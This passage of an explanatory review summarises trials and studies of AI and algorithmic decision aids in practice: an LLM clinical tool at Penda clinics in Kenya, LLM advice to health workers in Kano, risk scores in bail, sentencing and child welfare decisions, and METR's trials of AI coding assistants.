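| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

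All four reductions were statistically significant. But the physicians still found errors in about half of the treatment plans that clinicians wrote with the tool.

In the first month, clinicians with the tool made only 4.3% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda ran the model silently for the clinicians who didn't have the tool, so it could count the red alerts they would have seen. At first, about 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The figure fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. A clinic that installs the software without this effort may get results more like those of the first month.

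Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, but hardly changed in the group without it. The Polish colonoscopy study suggested the opposite, a loss of skill. However, clinicians who know what triggers an alert can also avoid one by writing fuller notes, without treating the patient any differently.

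The same problem affects the error rates, because the physicians judged only the written record. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If two clinicians ask the same questions and one writes down more of the answers, that clinician will seem to have taken a better history. A fuller note can also make a diagnosis look better supported. Clinicians with the tool spent longer on each visit (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0), so they may also have examined patients more thoroughly.

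Two physicians who rated the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would not favour either group, but if the physicians shared a preference for detailed notes, their ratings would favour one group. When OpenAI's models rated the records instead, the reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because a language model had influenced how clinicians wrote the notes. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

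The study found no clear difference in how patients felt. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.234). Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients, and what patients report can also be misleading. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, compared with 12.3%), perhaps because someone with a cold can be satisfied with an antibiotic they didn't need.

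### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a pragmatic trial at Penda's 16 clinics. Error ratings measure only the process of care, so the trial's main measure was a patient outcome. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

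The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or specialist care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and lost touch with fewer than 1% of them. Physicians then judged each possible failure. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

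| | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or hospitalisation | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Correct use of antibiotics for fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |

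None of these differences was statistically significant, and the tool did not measurably improve specific actions such as prescribing antibiotics correctly. But six Kenyan family physicians who reviewed 2,000 records rated those written with the tool higher. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions

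Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool (2.2% against 2.0%), but the odds ratio was below 1, which means the tool reduced it. The two results probably differ because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The researchers randomised officers, not patients, and officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients at one clinic, Zimmerman, but only 90 of the 675 at another, Pipeline. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for other reasons, such as sicker patients, the group that sees more patients at those clinics will have more failures.

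A made-up example with two clinics shows how this works.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 87 of 4,000 (2.2%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool reduces failures at both clinics, but the overall failure rate is higher with it because most of the patients treated with it are at Clinic A, where failures are common. The trial's adjusted odds ratio accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, so it is a fairer comparison than the raw percentages. Reports of the trial seem to conflict because they use different figures. WEMU reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, based on the adjusted figure, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care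 trial* gives the raw percentages.

The researchers' best estimate is that the tool prevents about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. They designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, and the result makes so large a benefit unlikely. Most of the range is on the side of benefit, but it also includes no effect, so the trial neither established the 23% as a benefit nor proved the tool useless.

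The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model estimates each clinic's result partly from the results at the others. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

### How officers responded to red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues also asked the panel to review 1,000 red alerts. The panel judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

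At least 150 of the 232 alerts that officers ignored must have contained good advice, because only 82 of the 1,000 alerts fell short of "mostly safe and appropriate". The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases (71.6%). In at least 484 of those, the officer had followed some or all of the advice. Many officers probably fixed part of a problem and left the rest.

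These figures suggest that under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance, at least for red alerts. But a panel reading a record may not know why an officer rejected the advice. The patient might have refused a test or been unable to pay for a drug. One clinician in the earlier study complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

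A review of an earlier version of the tool shows why officers shouldn't accept all its advice. According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), clinicians who used the tool removed all the risk in their original notes in 8.0% of visits. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* reports that the model gave actively harmful advice in 7.8% of visits, most often by recommending an unsuitable medicine. Clinicians adopted at least part of this advice in 59% of those cases, or about 4.6% of all visits. Follow-up found that no patients were harmed as a result.

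Penda's own staff had checked 99 outputs from the earlier version and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be well below one in a thousand. The two groups of reviewers therefore probably had different standards for harm, and any figure for "safe" advice depends partly on who rates it.

### Doctors who examined the same patients

Reviewers at Penda could not see what a clinician had failed to notice or write down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by having a physician examine every patient as well. Their working paper, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, covers 660 visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in early 2025 and has not been peer-reviewed.

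Each patient saw one of 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma that covers basic care. The worker wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments on it and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient without using either plan, so the model's advice could not affect anyone's care. Later, the physician compared the two plans without being told which was revised. Patients with relevant symptoms could have laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection.

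The comparison can detect small effects because each pair of plans comes from the same worker and concerns the same patient. Differences between patients or workers, which complicated the Penda trial, cannot explain the results. But the health workers knew that nobody would act on their plans, so they may have behaved differently than in ordinary work.

The workers said the advice helped them give better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The difference was only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The share of plans missing an important diagnosis stayed at 43%. The share leaving out a necessary medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered unhelpful. There was weak evidence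 that the advice prevented a few of the most harmful plans.

Academic doctors were more positive. They reviewed the plans for 59 patients, with access to the physician's notes and the test results, but never met the patients. The table compares their ratings with those of the physicians who had examined the patients.

| | Academic reviewers: original plans | Change after advice | Examining physicians: original plans | Change after advice |
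|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63% | −15.8 points | 93% | −3.6 points |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50% | −12.5 points | 91% | −5.0 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20% | −8.4 points | 47% | −6.5 points |

The improvements were statistically significant in the academic reviewers' ratings but not in the physicians'. The two groups' estimates differ less than this suggests, though, and are close for long-term harm. The physicians' results are also imprecise because they come from one rating for each of 59 patients. The percentages don't apply to ordinary visits, because the researchers chose patients whose physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between the two plans.

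Most of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academic reviewers had more training and may have given proper weight to the risk of a stroke years later, but the physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking the pills. Nobody followed the patients long enough to find out who was right.

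The laboratory tests don't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. They show what happened to the tests that health workers ordered.

| Share of patients | Original plan | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria: test ordered, no infection | 52.2% | 48.3% |
| Malaria: infection, no test ordered | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Urinary infection: test ordered, no infection | 7.1% | 10.7% |
| Urinary infection: infection, no test ordered | 3.7% | 3.4% |
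| Anaemia: test ordered, no anaemia | 8.2% | 13.4% |
| Anaemia: anaemia, no test ordered | 10.0% | 9.8% |

The advice reduced unnecessary malaria tests. But it also led workers to do more tests for anaemia and urinary infection, which found hardly any more illness. Workers added 27 anaemia tests, of which one was positive (3.7%), although about 11% of the patients studied for anaemia had it. Choosing patients at random from that group would probably have found more cases. The urinary infection tests cost only about 50 cents each, so even a few extra cases might justify them, but the model was not good at identifying who needed a test.

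In one case, a worker misunderstood the model's good advice, which was to make sure that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug. The patient turned out to have malaria, so the treatment was right, but only by luck.

### Why a better record may not mean better care

A model that reads the record has only the information the clinician has typed. If a health worker doesn't ask about a symptom, the model may give sensible advice about the wrong problem, as chatbots did when members of the public left out symptoms. Njeri's patient benefited because his heart rate was in the notes.

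Abaluck and colleagues tested how much missing facts mattered. They replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's, kept the worker's plan and ran the model again. Its recommendations about tests and medicines moved somewhat closer to the physician's decisions. But the model still made, on average, more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. Missing facts therefore explain only a small part of the disappointing result, unless the physicians' notes also left out important facts.

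The health workers' choices among the model's recommendations did little to help. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, 53% of which would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer. They accepted about 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the unhelpful ones. They did better with general advice to patients than with laboratory tests, where 53% of the changes they adopted moved the plan further from the physician's.

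The physician's plan was the standard of correctness for these figures, though it won't always have been right, and another language model, GPT-5, did the classifying. Still, the figures are consistent with the physicians' ratings, the laboratory results, and Vaccaro and colleagues' suspicion that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust themselves.

Even if a tool improves decisions, it may have little effect on health in the short run. In the first Penda study, physicians found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. So most of the errors must have had no effect that the trial could detect. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, told the University of Birmingham that many primary care patients have conditions that get better on their own.

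The two Penda studies can both be right. In the first, the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about 55 of every 1,000 visits. In the second, a trial, the best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000. These results are consistent if about one in eleven of the prevented errors would otherwise have led to a treatment failure within 14 days. Fourteen days is also too short to capture most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes.

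According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), researchers have to balance measures that are easy to attribute to the model against more important ones, such as death, that also depend on many other things. A laboratory result or a second examination is a useful compromise, because researchers can use it to check whether the clinician understood the patient's condition without waiting for rare events.

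### The case for using these tools anyway

The model cost four US cents per patient in the Penda trial, and average spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower with the tool. A clinic could therefore save money even if its patients recovered no faster. But the researchers decided only after the trial to look at spending, and the four cents doesn't include building the software or coaching staff. Better records can also help the next clinician who sees the patient. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

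Independent reviewers found no link between the tool and any of the 33 deaths and hospitalisations during the trial, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Safety reports from the first study suggest that some alerts could have prevented serious harm. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. The model was running in the background and had produced several red alerts that the clinician could not see. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died after the model recommended giving oxygen. The software was not yet displaying red alerts reliably, so the clinician may never have seen them.

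Care at Penda may also have been hard to improve. Penda already audited its clinicians, and an earlier system of fixed rules had helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with fewer resources might benefit more. The Kano study is a reason for caution, because the original plans there were much worse than the physicians' and the advice still brought little improvement.

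Newer models might give better advice than GPT-4o, which Penda chose partly because it answered quickly enough to be useful during a visit. Better advice could make a considerable difference in Kano, where more than a third of the recommendations moved plans further from the physician's. Penda's red alerts have less room for improvement, because the panel already approved of more than 90% of the advice. Getting officers to act fully on that advice might help more.

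Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of language models from 2026, one of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary to specialist care and one of a primary care chatbot designed with the local community. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor who was not involved in the Penda trial, told WEMU that the largest benefit might come from access to care. If a model drafted the notes, a clinician might have time to see more patients. To test that, researchers would have to count people who would otherwise have gone without care, and a trial that enrols only people who have already reached a clinic will miss them.

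## Do risk scores change the decisions of judges and child welfare workers?

Clinicians use a diagnostic tool to find out what is wrong with the patient, which is what they are trying to decide themselves, but a risk score may cover only part of what a judge has to decide. The score ranks people by how likely some future event is, such as a new arrest. When judges sentence someone, they also consider how much punishment the offence deserves and whether the person can be rehabilitated, so a judge who departs from the score has not necessarily misunderstood it.

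Most of the scores that courts use are simple. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, describe them as weighted checklists that add up points for things like age and earlier convictions. They usually predict a new arrest or conviction, which depends on whom the police stop and prosecutors charge as well as on who commits crimes.

It is harder to say when a decision is wrong if judges have aims other than preventing crime. Suppose a 19-year-old has a 30% chance of reoffending and a 45-year-old has a 20% chance. A judge jails only the older man, because he thinks young people are less to blame. He jailed the wrong man if the only aim is to prevent crime, but he may have made no mistake if the law allows leniency towards the young. In that case, showing him the score again won't change his mind.

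### What a simulation of bail decisions promised

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until trial. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used records of these decisions in New York City to estimate what would happen if an algorithm made them. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the simulation suggested that crime could fall by up to 24% without an increase in the jail population, and racial disparities could also fall.

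Nobody knows what detained people would have done if released, so the researchers used differences in how often judges release defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80, and the court assigns cases to them more or less at random. From the lenient judge's 90, the algorithm picks the ten it rates riskiest to jail. The researchers then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the 80 the strict judge released. If the algorithm's group commits fewer crimes, the algorithm chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did.

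The simulation is a clever way to compare predictions, but it assumes that the algorithm's choice is final. Courts give the score to a judge, who can ignore it. The simulation also counts the leniency in the example above as a prediction error that an algorithm could correct. If judges know that young defendants are riskier and release them anyway, better predictions alone would not achieve the full 24%.

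### Kentucky after 2011

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) studied more than a million criminal cases from the state. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of people released before trial rose only slightly, and the change wore off as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. The law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once Stevenson allowed for trends that differed across the state.

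In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) note that whether risk scores reduce incarceration, as people often hope, depends on how judges use them. Albright (2025) studied a different Kentucky programme, which gave judges no say and automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. It cut the total time they spent in detention by 43%. The share who missed a court date rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the rise in new arrests (0.7 points) could easily be due to chance. For each extra missed court date, people spent 26 fewer days in jail.

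The two results aren't directly comparable, because the automatic rule covered only minor cases, where release is least controversial. The rule's effect also didn't come from predicting better than judges. But its result suggests that the 2011 law had a small effect more because of judges' discretion than because too few people could safely be released.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing across the state in July 2002. It applied to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and who would otherwise have faced jail or prison under the state's guidelines. The state wanted to divert the lowest-risk 25% to probation or another lighter punishment. If a defendant scored below the cutoff, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" was ticked on the front of the judge's paperwork. Judges did not have to follow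 the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges paid attention to the recommendation by comparing defendants who scored just below the cutoff with those who scored just above it. People a point apart are much alike, so a sudden difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the recommendation affected sentences, although judges diverted fewer than half of the people it covered.

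Stevenson and Doleac then compared the change in sentences for defendants who were eligible for the score with the change for those who were not. The score had no net effect on how many eligible people were locked up or for how long. Judges gave shorter sentences to low scorers and longer ones to high scorers, and the two changes cancelled out.

The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, which could still have happened if judges were now locking up the riskier people. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time, which suggests that they did not find it very useful.

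The main reason seems to be age. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they received higher risk scores, but judges and prosecutors often treated youth as a reason for leniency. The table shows how sentences for defendants under 23 changed compared with those for older defendants, and how they would have changed if judges had always followed the recommendations.

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always complied |
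|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

The score still made things worse for young defendants, but judges prevented most of the harm by not always following it. In doing so, they also gave up some of the benefit the state had hoped for. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether the judges were right depends on what punishment is for, so it can't be determined from reoffending rates.

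Judges did not always use their discretion in favour of disadvantaged defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. Some judges took more account of the score than others, and racial disparities grew in the courts where it seemed to have the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

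Stevenson and Doleac also considered two other reasons why reoffending did not fall. The first was that prison might make people more likely to commit crimes later, offsetting the gain from locking up riskier people, but they found that people who were locked up reoffended less for up to seven years after sentencing. The second was that the score predicted reoffending poorly, and even a model they built themselves explained less than 3% of the variation. The score and their model could still sort many defendants by risk, but judges may already have known much of the information in the scores.

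Virginia's separate risk score for sex offenders unintentionally reduced both the number of people sent to prison and the average sentence. A high score raised the maximum recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300%, while a low score had no formal consequence. High scorers got longer sentences, but low scorers got shorter ones, and this outweighed the increase. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score made it safer for judges to be lenient, because they could point to the score if the person later committed a serious crime and the public was angry. This is a guess, but it fits what judges told them in interviews about the pressure to be harsh.

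Tulane University (2024) gave a more favourable account of a sentencing tool, reporting that its recommendations shortened jail terms by an average of nearly a month. Among people for whom the tool recommended an alternative to jail, about 14% reoffended when the judge agreed, compared with about 26% when the judge jailed them anyway. Ian Ho, one of the researchers, presented this as a reason to follow the tool's advice.

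Comparing low-scoring defendants who were jailed with those who were released does not show that jail causes reoffending. A judge may jail a low-scoring defendant because of something the checklist leaves out, such as threats made to a witness. If judges are good at recognizing such risks, the people they jail will reoffend more often than the people they release, whatever effect jail has. Stevenson and Doleac also found that incarceration reduced reoffending in Virginia, which makes it less likely that jail caused the difference.

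### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Differences between years or between courts can have other causes, so the best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and nine facts about a person's criminal history to rate the risk of missing a court date, of committing a new crime and of committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail, which the person must pay to go free, or a signature bond, which costs nothing up front. The judge saw the score in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

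In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests. The percentages below are calculated from the counts they report.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge set cash bail when the score recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
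| Judge set cash bail when the score recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

As in Virginia, the score had some influence, but it moved harsher treatment from one group to another instead of reducing it. The judge also remained more lenient than the score, which recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases.

To find out whether the decisions got better, the researchers call cash bail a mistake if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can observe that for someone who had to pay bail, but randomisation makes it possible to compare the number of mistakes in the two groups. The groups are alike, so about the same number of people in each would have behaved well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 20 more of these people in one group than in the other, about 20 fewer people in that group had to pay bail unnecessarily.

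Here is an example with made-up numbers.

| Per 1,000 people | Without the score | With the score | Change in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, behaved well | 600 | 620 | 20 fewer unnecessary bails |
| Signature bond, new crime | 150 | 140 | 10 fewer harmful releases |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 250 | 240 | – |

In this example, the method shows that the score prevents 30 mistakes per 1,000 people, but it can't give the total number of mistakes because nobody knows how many of the 250 people given cash bail needed it. The method assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which would be false if, for example, the judge told people their scores and this frightened them into turning up to court.

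In the trial data, the score hardly changed the judge's share of mistakes. None of the differences was statistically significant for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, and the estimates were fairly precise. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, also found little overall effect. It found some suggestive evidence that the score made the judge less harsh towards women and stricter with men rated as risky, which could cancel out in an average.

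### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the score made the decision, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still narrow down how such decisions would have turned out. The results would have differed only where the score and the judge disagreed. The judge decided 943 cases without the score. In 195 of them, the judge gave a signature bond and the score recommended cash bail, and the researchers know how those people behaved. In another 89, the judge set cash bail and the score recommended a signature bond, so the researchers don't know how those people would have behaved on a signature bond.

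Suppose that 15 of the 195 people committed a new violent crime. Following the score would have avoided those 15 mistakes but imposed unnecessary bail on the other 180. At best for the score, none of the people in the 89 unknown cases would have committed a violent crime, and following it would have avoided another 89 mistakes. That would still leave 76 more mistakes than the judge made (180 − 15 − 89).

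The real analysis, which also uses data from the other half of the trial, reached a similar conclusion. Following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, whether or not the judge saw the score, and to more mistakes overall about violent crime. The decisions of Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each person, were also harsher than the judge's.

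But this comparison treats an unnecessary bail and a missed violent crime as equally bad, so the researchers worked out how the result changes with the weight given to each. For violent crime, the judge clearly did better than the score if an unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed crime. Many people would say that a violent crime is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary bail, and at that weighting the data do not show which is better. For missed court dates, the judge clearly did better only if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. The score did not clearly do better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

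The trial shows little benefit from giving this score to this judge. Other judges may use it differently, and the data were interim results from about 40% of the cases enrolled. The same judge decided cases with and without the score. If he learned from the score which facts mattered and then used them in cases without it, both groups would have improved and the trial would not have shown the benefit. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that a test for such carry-over found none but may have been too weak to detect it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice they reviewed dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool.

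*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, similarly concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

### A faulty score at a child welfare hotline

In the trial, the judge rejected many recommendations, but it was hard to tell whether he rejected the right ones. A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a better chance to study this. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, explains that workers can see what the caller said and hundreds of items from government records, including the family's criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare services. That is too much to take in during a call, so the county introduced a score that summarises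 the records. It estimates how likely the child welfare system is to record a bad outcome for the children in the following months. The county's guidelines strongly encourage workers to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

For a time, the software miscalculated some of the information about families' past contact with child welfare services, so workers saw wrong scores for some families. The researchers later calculated the correct scores. They found that workers changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes in its summary of the study that workers could still see the correct history in the county's records.

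This is some of the best evidence that people can catch a tool's errors in ordinary work, because the errors were real and nobody had designed the cases as a test. It doesn't show that workers knew about the fault. A worker who read the file and formed her own view would tend to agree with correct scores more often than with wrong ones, even without noticing anything odd about the scores. The result for the child is the same either way, but it matters to the county because a worker who didn't notice the fault would never report it.

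Workers also reduced a racial disparity in the scores. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared four years of workers' decisions with decisions based on the score alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation would have been 20% with the score alone, and the workers reduced it to 9%. In interviews, workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and made allowances for the score's limitations.

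### Why online participants did worse

These results differ sharply from those of *Disparate Interactions*, an online experiment by Green and Chen (2019). Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted how defendants would behave if released before trial, some with the help of a risk score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score did alone. They could not reliably judge the score's accuracy or their own. The score also raised their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

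The most important difference is probably that the hotline workers had more information than Green and Chen's participants. The participants had only a short profile of each defendant, and a statistical model can usually combine a few such facts better than a person can, so when they departed from the score they mostly added random error. A hotline worker has heard the caller and may know that a frightening record is ten years old, or that a family with a clean record has just moved from another state. The hotline workers also used the tool every day and could learn its weaknesses from experience and from colleagues, while participants in an online experiment have neither the time nor the colleagues to do so.

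But extra information doesn't guarantee fair decisions. Virginia's judges knew far more about defendants than the online participants did, yet they too were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Green and Chen's experiment was a poor guide to how well hotline workers would handle errors, but it found a kind of bias that also occurs in real courts.

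### Overrides that were mistakes

None of the Allegheny results shows how often workers were wrong to override a score. Suppose workers decide not to investigate 30 families with high scores, and the hotline later receives new reports about six of them. Those six decisions may have been mistakes, although a new report does not prove that the first one was true. Some of the other 24 families may have harmed a child without anyone reporting it.

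It is no easier to tell whether the score was right in the cases that workers did investigate. An investigation may prevent harm, which makes a correct high score look like a false alarm, as with the hospital alerts described earlier. It may also lead the county to take the child into care. If the score counts that as a bad outcome, the investigation has helped to make the prediction come true.

The finding of a smaller racial gap has the same limitation. Workers may have spared Black families needless investigations by overriding scores that were too high, or left children at risk by overriding scores that were correct. Cheng's comparison of referral rates is consistent with either, and probably both happened. To find out how often each happened, the county would need data on the children's outcomes that did not depend on its own decision to investigate, such as hospital records of injuries.

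## Do AI assistants raise output in real jobs as much as tests suggest?

Software is a good place to see whether success in tests leads to more finished work. Programmers took up AI assistants early, and their work is easier to judge than a hotline worker's decision, which may take years to prove right or wrong. Researchers can time a programmer's work and check whether the code runs.

Early experiments suggested that AI assistants help programmers work faster. Lobentanzer describes one in which programmers all wrote the same small web server, and those using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, finished 56% faster. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The researchers chose the task in both experiments,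 and Paradis and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to other or later tools.

### Experienced developers who became slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The trial used work the developers had chosen themselves. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

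The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs. Each task took about two hours on average. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
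| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The developers expected a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it, but it took 119. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell which tasks would take longer but were wrong about whether AI would help.

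Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. AI also slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. A developer who already knows which line to change gains little from a suggestion but still has to read it. The developers could choose to work without the AI, so the slowdown also came partly from poor choices about when to use it.

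Becker and colleagues call these explanations tentative and say AI might well help on small new projects or unfamiliar code. However, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and found that those with a code-completion assistant finished 26% more tasks, with larger gains for less experienced developers. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. The number of finished tasks can also rise because people split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI.

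### The 2026 follow-up

The slowdown happened with tools that are now old. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these estimates.

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
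| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates show a gain from AI, but neither rules out no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing from the data. More developers than before refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

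Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven, so the ten tasks take 17 hours instead of 20, a saving of 15%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

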